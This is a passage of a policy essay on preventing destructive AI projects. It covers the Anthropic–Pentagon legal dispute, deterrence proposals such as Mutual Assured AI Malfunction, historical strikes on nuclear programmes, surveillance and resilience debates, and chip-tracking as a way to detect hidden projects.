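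The second argument is about reliability. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, which raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that government lawyers argued at a hearing in May that Anthropic might shut off its software at any time because of its "ideological" views. Nobody can fully inspect how a model works, so a customer has to trust the company that trains it. Even if Anthropic couldn't change a model already in use, it would shape the next version, and the military cannot use old versions forever. The Pentagon also wanted a quick and complete break, because examining every contractor's use of Claude would be slow and uncertain.

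Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and it argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Amodei accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Before the designation, he had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use its executive had questioned.

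Anthropic denied that it could sabotage anything. It presented evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this evidence. Anthropic also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

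Two courts reached different results under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair process. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would.

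On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that the person's motives don't matter. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". The judges accepted the argument about future versions and found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

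Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law covers hidden, hostile acts, not an honest contractual restriction. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and its petition was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

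The government is right that a company's veto is a poor substitute for public oversight. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and another supplier might refuse to support a legitimate defence or secretly favour one side in a war. But "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard against a government's own secret project, because the government's lawyers would decide in secret what was lawful.

A supplier also has to know about a demand to refuse it, and it may never learn about a hidden one. Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were only contractual. The company couldn't see what officials asked Claude to do, so a secret project could have broken the terms without Anthropic knowing.

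One company's refusal does not deprive a government of AI either. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Refusal could stop a project only if every capable supplier refused and no open-weight model was good enough. Even then, Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the Defense Production Act might let the government compel companies to work for it, though lawyers disagree about how far that power extends.

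The refusal made a private disagreement over military AI public while the Pentagon was still negotiating, and the lawsuits put internal emails and memos on the record. Official checks often cannot do this. Anthropic lost its military business because of the refusal, and it told the appeals court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts.

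## The case for threats, sabotage and force

When a government builds destructive AI in its own laboratories and refuses inspections, only other governments are left to stop it. They can threaten that government, sabotage the project or bomb the laboratories. None of this requires the builder's consent, a treaty or evidence that would satisfy a court.

The case for threats is strongest where no agreement holds. A state can ignore a ban, and export controls do little if it makes its own chips. A credible threat can still discourage it from starting a project, because leaders will hesitate to spend billions on something a rival will wreck. If they believe the threat, nobody has to carry it out. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that threats could also lead to a treaty, because rivals who distrust each other are unlikely to accept a halt unless each can detect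 a violation and stop it.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means using a threat to make an action less attractive. In deterrence by denial, the threat is that the action will fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invader would probably lose. Threatening to sabotage an AI project is deterrence by denial. In deterrence by punishment, the threat is that the action will leave a state worse off even if it succeeds. Economic sanctions are one example, and threatening to attack a country's power stations in response to its AI project is another.

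Sabotage has to be very reliable to deter a government that expects a large prize. Suppose a government values a finished system at ten times what it costs to build. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to make the project not worth starting. If the government also faced a punishment worth five times the project's cost whenever the project was stopped, a success rate just above 60 percent would be enough. Punishment can therefore make up for unreliable sabotage, but it is more likely than sabotage to start a war.

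### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal of this kind is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that a country with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, and that a country that lost control of it could destroy them all. They conclude that rivals would disable a project that came close to superintelligence, and that a government that expected this would hold back.

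The attacks would escalate in steps, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest step gives the other government a chance to stop before the conflict grows.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating one in return. Under MAIM, however, states threaten to strike before a project succeeds rather than retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

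Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* points out that MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. It predicts that governments will attack each other's projects anyway, and recommends that they make this less dangerous by discussing what would provoke an attack, building data centers far from cities, leaving them unfortified and accepting inspections. Terrorists may not respond to threats, so the proposal relies on chip controls and security to keep them from getting dangerous AI.

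MAIM works only if a rival detects the project, both sides understand what would provoke an attack, the attack stops the project, and the retaliation stays limited. Critics have challenged each of these conditions.

### Seeing the project and knowing the limit

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments could easily misjudge a rival's progress. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm because they were watching chips. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with R1, a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Each side would also have reason to spread false information about its progress. Spying for warning signs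 could look like an attempt to steal the technology.

The clearest limit in the proposal is fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped write MIRI's draft treaty, objects that this limit comes too late. Developers automate research gradually, so a rival may be unable to identify when they crossed it. He also finds the reasoning circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a government needs inspectors to know when to carry out the threat.

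Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which is long enough to respond. They also think vague limits can deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on US infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

That example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a power grid failure, while a rival's AI project may produce no such visible event until someone uses the system. AI built for mass killing is even harder to detect, since a team can fine-tune a model for that purpose without anything as conspicuous as thousands of automated researchers. MAIM could discourage a giant project that both sides are watching, but it does little to deter a covert one whose leaders expect to stay hidden.

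### Whether an attack would stop the project

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to disrupt. The hardware costs billions of dollars, the data centers are too large and hot to bury easily, and security at most AI companies is lax. A government could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would slow its project.

Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay AI development. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. The chips are spread across many buildings run by different organisations. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other in secret, and both keep advancing, but more slowly. Even cyberattacks and missile strikes never halted AI development in those games, though Abecassis admits the sample is small.

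The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that open attacks would do better. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and two colleagues also questioned the incentive to comply. A government that obeys the threat gives up its project anyway, so it may as well continue and risk losing it.

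Hendrycks and Khoja answer that trying would still have serious drawbacks. The government would have to protect its project against attack, and refusing all negotiation would show rivals that it was hostile. But states protect plenty of military work for ordinary reasons, so a fortified data center is weak evidence of a plan to dominate or kill anyone.

Better protection against sabotage could also make the threats more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become resistant to it, only the threat of missile attack will remain, which would be very unstable.

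### Whether retaliation would stay limited

The attacker also has to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American superintelligence than nuclear war.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. But they think leaders might risk war, as American leaders did in the Cuban missile crisis, if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A war over Taiwan could also make strikes on data centers seem less extreme.

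Burdette and Demelash, researchers at RAND, judged in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that war was unlikely in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent someone else from gaining one. Force would then be used to protect the country that had already built human-level AI and to stop others from building it.

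Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would slow AI development by six months or more. The inputs are personal guesses, but many things would have to go right for the proposal to work.

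Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it rewards whoever strikes first, whereas nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to hit back. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment that would justify an attack, and therefore argues that the United States and China should promise not to attack each other's AI and should make their data centers and infrastructure more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over restricting AI progress.

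Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. They have a point about fear and poor intelligence, which would exist without the proposal. But they want governments to leave their data centers visible and vulnerable, while Mazarr wants governments to disperse, conceal and harden them. Mazarr's approach should make a surprise attack less tempting, but it would also make a destructive project harder to find and stop.

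### Force as part of a treaty

Abecassis accepts deterrence but wants governments to set the limit earlier. They could threaten to act when a rival builds advanced chip factories or gathers enough chips for frontier training. Outsiders can see these steps more easily, and an attack at that stage would come before there was a dangerous model to copy. But governments would be threatening one another over buildings with mostly peaceful uses, and everyone would lose some of the benefits of advanced AI.

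MIRI's draft treaty takes this idea further, making force the last step after diplomacy and sanctions. The treaty's monitoring could expose a secret breach, but it couldn't stop a state that broke the rules openly or never joined. Scher and colleagues would therefore threaten both kinds of state with force.

A treaty would answer some of the objections to MAIM. Governments would agree in advance on numerical limits for chips and training runs, and inspectors would supply evidence that doesn't come only from one side's spies. But a treaty wouldn't make China or the United States less able to retaliate, so the threat would be credible against a small state that both opposed, but much less credible against either of them.

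### What happened in Iraq and Iran

Governments have used force and sabotage against suspected nuclear weapons programmes several times. Three cases show how long these methods can delay a programme and how the target may respond.

| Case | What outsiders knew | What the attack destroyed | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's air strike on Osirak, Iraq, June 1981 | France had sold Iraq the reactor openly, and international inspectors had access | The reactor, before it began operating | Disputed; Israel feared a bomb within a few years, but later studies doubt that the reactor suited the purpose | Began a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
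| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | An opposition group had exposed the Natanz enrichment plant in 2002, and inspectors were monitoring it | About 1,000 centrifuges | From almost nothing to two years | Replaced the machines; later began enriching at Fordow, a mountain site it had already started building |
| Israeli and American strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Inspectors had measured enough enriched uranium for about ten bombs, if Iran enriched it further | Thousands of centrifuges and other equipment at the main sites; Israel also killed nuclear scientists | From a few months, in an early US intelligence assessment, to two years, according to the Pentagon | Suspended cooperation with inspectors and kept building at a deeper site near Natanz |

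The attackers in all three cases knew where to strike, partly because inspectors had been there. They were less sure of the programmes' purpose. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though it had far more highly enriched uranium than its civilian programme needed. Governments would find it even harder to establish the purpose of an AI project.

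Osirak is the best evidence that a strike can backfire. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from interviews and Iraqi sources that Saddam Hussein's government had no full weapons programme before the attack, and that the attack pushed it to start one. Thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, and outsiders learned its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. Defenders of the strike can reply that Iraq never rebuilt the reactor and still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Both claims can be true, because the attack could have prompted a full weapons programme while also forcing Iraq onto a slower, secret route to a bomb.

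Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet, despite its fame, affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges within its reach. The 2025 strikes on Iran destroyed much more equipment, but afterward inspectors could no longer account for the uranium. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, eight months after those strikes ended.

Retaliation for the strikes on nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran was limited. Iraq was already fighting Iran when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and Syria did not respond when Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. In June 2025 Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but gave notice before it attacked an American base in Qatar. None of these countries had nuclear weapons, so their restraint is weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond to an attack on its data centers.

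Public strikes harm the attacker diplomatically even when nobody retaliates, because their legality is uncertain. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak attack. The UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an imminent one, but a half-trained model would rarely qualify.

AI projects could also recover faster than nuclear ones. If better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, destroying two-thirds of a project's chips would set it back about a year, even if it never replaced them. Destroying 11 percent would set it back less than six weeks. These figures assume that the project can use the latest algorithms and that its finished work survives. An attack that also removed key researchers' access to the project, or destroyed the only copies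 of its results, would delay the project longer, but an attacker could rarely be sure that no other copy existed.

### Quiet sabotage

Quiet sabotage is a way to halt a project without announcing it. The United States and Israel have never officially admitted responsibility for Stuxnet. Iranian technicians reportedly blamed faulty parts at first, and Iran did not go to war over it. Quiet sabotage is easier than an air strike to attempt against a powerful country, because the target can treat the damage as an accident.

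Keeping sabotage secret weakens it as a deterrent. Other governments don't learn what provoked the attack, so it sets no public rule against building AI for mass harm. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible, because a general risk of sabotage is enough to put leaders off. But this only works if the leaders suspect sabotage. If they blame their engineers instead, they will hire better ones and continue the project.

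Secrecy also removes the usual checks on mistakes. A few officials might act on intelligence that nobody else has tested, and if they damaged a drug company's research, the public might never find out. Sabotage can spread beyond its target, as Stuxnet did when it infected tens of thousands of computers outside Iran, which helped security researchers discover it. And the makers of a destructive model might still use it if an attack had made it less reliable.

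A delay is most valuable when governments use the time for something else, such as negotiating. In 2015, Iran agreed to put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into monitored storage and give up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. That was a much larger reduction than Stuxnet had achieved, and inspectors could confirm it. Supporters of force can argue that sabotage and the threat of bombing helped persuade Iran to negotiate. Sanctions were hurting Iran at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the sabotage and threats contributed. The limits also began to break down after the United States left the deal in 2018.

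## The case against broad restrictions, and for defences

Bans, treaties, export controls, inspections and air strikes aim to stop someone from building destructive AI. Some critics think reliably stopping every such project would require powers more dangerous than most of the projects. They would put more effort into defences that make attacks fail.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for far-reaching control, though he also describes the dangers of such control. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks only luck has kept people from drawing one so far.

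Suppose physicists in the 1930s had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have removed those materials from the economy, and other scientists would soon have made the same discovery. A few people would have used it to destroy cities. A downloadable AI model that let almost anyone kill millions would create a similar problem.

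Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. Police cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. No world authority can make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so much that some, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

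Bostrom finds the milder remedies insufficient. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Halving the number of such people might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because very few people would be enough to cause mass harm with a sufficiently destructive technology. That leaves policing good enough to catch every plotter in time, and a world authority to compel states that refuse to carry out such policing.

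To show what such policing could involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI analyses the recordings. If it flags suspicious activity, an officer can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost $140 per person a year, which is less than 1 percent of world output. Encryption would not prevent the monitoring, because the cameras would see every screen. Governments would have to build the system in advance, because that would take years and a black ball might give only hours or days of warning.

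Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true or that governments should build the panopticon. He told the student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He concedes that such a system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Even a system on standby would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". One possible safeguard is to require several independent bodies to agree before anyone can use the system.

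### What surveillance would put at risk

Civil-liberties writers disagree about why surveillance harms people whom the state leaves alone. On a common liberal view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Neo-republican philosophers define freedom as not being subject to someone else's unchecked power, so people are less free if officials could watch them at will, even if the officials never look. On that view, a surveillance system kept on standby would do harm from the day it was built. Horňanová (2024), in *How to be free when the state is watching?*, concludes that the neo-republican view better captures how mass surveillance threatens freedom.

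Existing surveillance programmes give little reason to trust the safeguards. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) quotes the political scientist Steven Feldstein, who found that even democracies with strong courts and oversight "frequently fail to protect individual rights" when they run such programmes. It adds that a stable regime of total surveillance could itself count as an existential catastrophe, because that term includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

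Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes a historical argument for the same fear. States caused the human-made disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. A world state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have a reason to crush dissent.

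Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims. The main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who suffers in China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is weak evidence, but the number of people who want to cause mass harm surely depends partly on how governments treat people. Ćirković would rather map in advance which lines of research lead to dangerous technologies, so governments can steer development away from them.

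Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what humanity's safety requires. They distinguish a threat, which has a direct and visible cause, from a risk, which covers anything that might make harm possible later. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but powers against risks can keep growing. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states would use these powers to pursue their own interests in the name of humanity.

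These objections are much stronger against the panopticon than against a register of AI chips. Inspectors can count chips in a data center without watching anyone at home or learning the owner's secrets. But if better algorithms forced governments to lower the limit until it covered every gaming computer, enforcing it would require something much closer to Bostrom's system.

### Rules that mainly bind the law-abiding

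The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a more practical objection in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They argue that restrictions on what AI companies may release burden toolmakers and their customers instead of the people who cause harm. Rivals can match the leading models within months, so a government that wanted to deny dangerous AI to everyone would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

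Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption as a warning. It limited exports of encryption software, proposed a back door for itself and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government was right that criminals would use encryption. But courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

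A rule can favour those who break it. Tabarrok gives the example of laser enrichment, a cheaper way to enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. If the United States or the United Nations banned it, companies such as General Electric and Hitachi would comply, but North Korea might not, which would leave the method largely to the most dangerous users.

This criticism is strongest against licences and disclosure rules and weaker against chip controls, because a factory that refuses to sell to a violator restricts the violator directly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept chip export controls as a "modest intervention" and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they object that a few months' delay achieves little if nobody uses the time, and that one breakthrough in cheaper training could make the whole approach fail.

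### Who would control the power to stop a project

An authority that can halt any AI project also decides who may have advanced AI. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would hold most of that power. Kapoor and Narayanan add that AI will not be the last powerful dual-use technology, so governments could claim similar powers over each new one.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) defends giving institutions a veto over military uses of research. It accepts that officials could misuse the veto to suppress research into their own wrongdoing, as authoritarian governments have done by appealing to national security. To limit this risk, it proposes confining the veto to specific military uses and letting international observers take part. It also argues that imperfect control is better than none.

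A veto over AI research would be hard to limit to weapons projects. A weapons project can look like drug discovery, so an official with the power to stop one could also stop the other. Governments can also invest in defences, which would give them little new power to forbid research.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which supports strong controls, still lists how to avoid authoritarianism as an open research question. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the danger that measures against extinction do more harm than good, and calls for more democratic judgment about those measures.

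### Doubts that mass harm is close

Many critics also think the danger is smaller or further away than supporters of restrictions assume. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacks a forecast in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, though that essay is mainly about AI that acts on its own. Pinker's 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* also addressed deliberate harm, drawing on the writer Kevin Kelly's argument that a more powerful technology takes more people to turn into a weapon, which gives more people a chance to stop it. The economist Robin Hanson also doubts that mass destruction is getting easier for small groups, according to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*.

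Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), argues that AI will change society gradually. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expects transformative effects to take decades and thinks the world is "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, though with work left to do. But slow adoption by businesses is little comfort here because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

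Their better argument is that an attack takes more than information. Someone who wants to release a pathogen still has to buy materials, find equipment and master laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. This is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot could turn a novice into a mass killer. It is less reassuring about a state with its own laboratories, and Kelly's argument is weaker if AI systems can replace the specialists who might otherwise refuse or report the work.

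The critics also disagree with one another about AI. *AI is not normal technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as just another tool, but says their policies may be right. It argues that the faster attackers improve, the riskier it is for defenders to slow down.

### How defences would work

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For destructive AI, this means making the attacks it could plan or carry out less likely to succeed.

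A person who wants to make a virus from a genetic sequence usually has to order DNA from a company. Screening software compares each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, staff review any match, and the company checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that toxic proteins redesigned with AI often got past the software. Suppliers then updated the software, and it caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work.

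Screening fails if one supplier skips it or if the buyer owns a machine that makes DNA. Bostrom therefore suggests that a few closely monitored companies should provide DNA as a service instead of selling such machines to anyone. This is still a restriction, but it is much narrower than a limit on AI.

Vaccines are a response to an attack, so speed matters. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and AI that designs vaccines faster would do little to shorten either.

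Air filters can help before anyone has identified the pathogen. If ventilation replaces the air in a room twice an hour, adding a filter equivalent to four more replacements an hour cuts the concentration of airborne virus by about two-thirds. Suppose each patient normally infects 2.5 others, all through shared indoor air, and infections fall in proportion to the concentration. With such filters everywhere, each patient would infect about 0.8 others and the outbreak would shrink. The real effect would be smaller, because people also infect each other at close range and by touch.

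Power and water companies can keep their control systems off the internet, stock spare parts and train staff to run equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours, largely by driving to substations and switching equipment back on by hand. A fully automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

### Whether repairs keep up with discoveries

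Developers can also give defenders new AI capabilities before anyone else. This follows from Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protection arrives first.

The largest test so far began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 flaws by June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October Anthropic reorganised and widened defenders' access, but experts said that fixing the flaws remained the bottleneck (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

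A flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a fix and gets users to install it. Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws it has found in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. In early September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that had been reported to maintainers but not fixed. By November the numbers were 217 and 4,866, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The fixed share of reported flaws had fallen from about 9 to 4 percent.

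Many findings also waste maintainers' time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 1,654 duplicates among nearly 38,000 findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

The ledger understates how quickly defenders fix flaws. It leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, as Cornelißen notes in *Glasswing* (2026). Newer figures from Anthropic are also better, though the two sets may not count the same things. By the end of November, the company counted 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 problems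 in its own systems, which suggests that an organisation with money and control over its code can repair it much faster than volunteers can.

So far the backlog has not led to a known wave of attacks. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. But some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers may be using flaws that defenders have not found.

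Meanwhile, companies are adding new software that needs defending. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built on a standard that connects AI assistants to other computer systems. Developers had fixed the five flaws that the firm made public, but many of those it reported privately remained unfixed.

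A head start therefore helps only to the extent that defenders can make repairs before it ends. If open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, a hospital that takes a year to install updates gains little from the delay. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing at hospitals, schools, power grids and small public agencies, which often cannot afford it.

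### When attack is cheaper than defence

Kapoor and Narayanan are hopeful because earlier software tools helped defenders more than attackers. For years, free programs have found flaws at a scale no human could match, and defenders gained more from them because they had better access to their own systems. That worked partly because a software company can send the same fix to millions of computers. A city cannot replace the ventilation in its buildings that way, and no building code would protect it from a nuclear weapon. Bostrom warns that protective technology is not a solution where attack keeps the advantage over defence.

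Tabarrok answers that most dangerous inventions probably have an antidote, so faster and broader research should make the world safer. In this model, antidotes are more likely to arrive in time if researchers draw many balls at once, but the effect can be small. If 100 inventions include one danger and one antidote, and they arrive one at a time in random order, the danger comes first half the time. If they arrive ten at a time, the danger comes first about 45 percent of the time. An antidote also helps only if someone manufactures and installs it, as the unrepaired software shows.

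Defences work even when no one knows who is building an AI system to cause mass harm. An air filter, for example, protects people whether or not anyone has found a covert project or proved its purpose, and it also helps against flu. But a builder can study public defences and choose an attack they do not cover, and an AI system might make that choice easier.

Prevention and defence together can do much more than either alone. If prevention stopped 80 percent of projects and defences stopped 80 percent of the attacks that remained, only 4 percent of projects would succeed. That assumes the two fail independently, but a capable state might well defeat both.

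Defence also needs competent government. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to share warnings, and thousands of local institutions have to act on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for doing this well, and think this is one reason restricting a few AI companies looks attractive.

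## Whether a hidden AI project can be found

Police, inspectors and foreign governments have to find a project before they can stop it, whereas defences can protect people from an attacker nobody has identified. Supporters of a verified limit think almost any large project could be found. Sceptics reply that a dangerous project could be small, and that better algorithms let it shrink every year. Both can be right, because the chance of finding a project depends heavily on how many chips it needs.

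Whether a hidden AI project can be found depends partly on whether it hides its building or only the work done inside. Counting chips and studying satellite images are much more useful for finding a secret building than for detecting forbidden work in a known one.

### Chips and money

A project's first physical trace is usually its chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. But knowing who owns the chips doesn't show which building they are in. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centers covers only about 15 percent of the chips, partly because it includes only large sites. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributes about 1.1 million to China. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted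 for.

Smuggling tests how well sellers and governments keep track of chips in practice. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock.

Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged by prosecutors and journalists, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. The two methods gave fairly close estimates, about 530,000 and 700,000, but both depend on reporting about the visible part of the trade.

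Investigators can sometimes spot missing chips by comparing two sets of records. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that American officials suspect of diverting chips, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar gap in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps suggest smuggling, but they don't show who has the chips now.

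Smaller projects are harder to detect through their spending. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, and banks, suppliers and budget officials would all have a chance to notice. A hundred H100s would cost about $3 million, an ordinary purchase for a university or a hospital group. Sellers also check large orders more closely. One $120 million order, supposedly for a Chinese appliance company, was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia's staff.

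### Construction, electricity and heat

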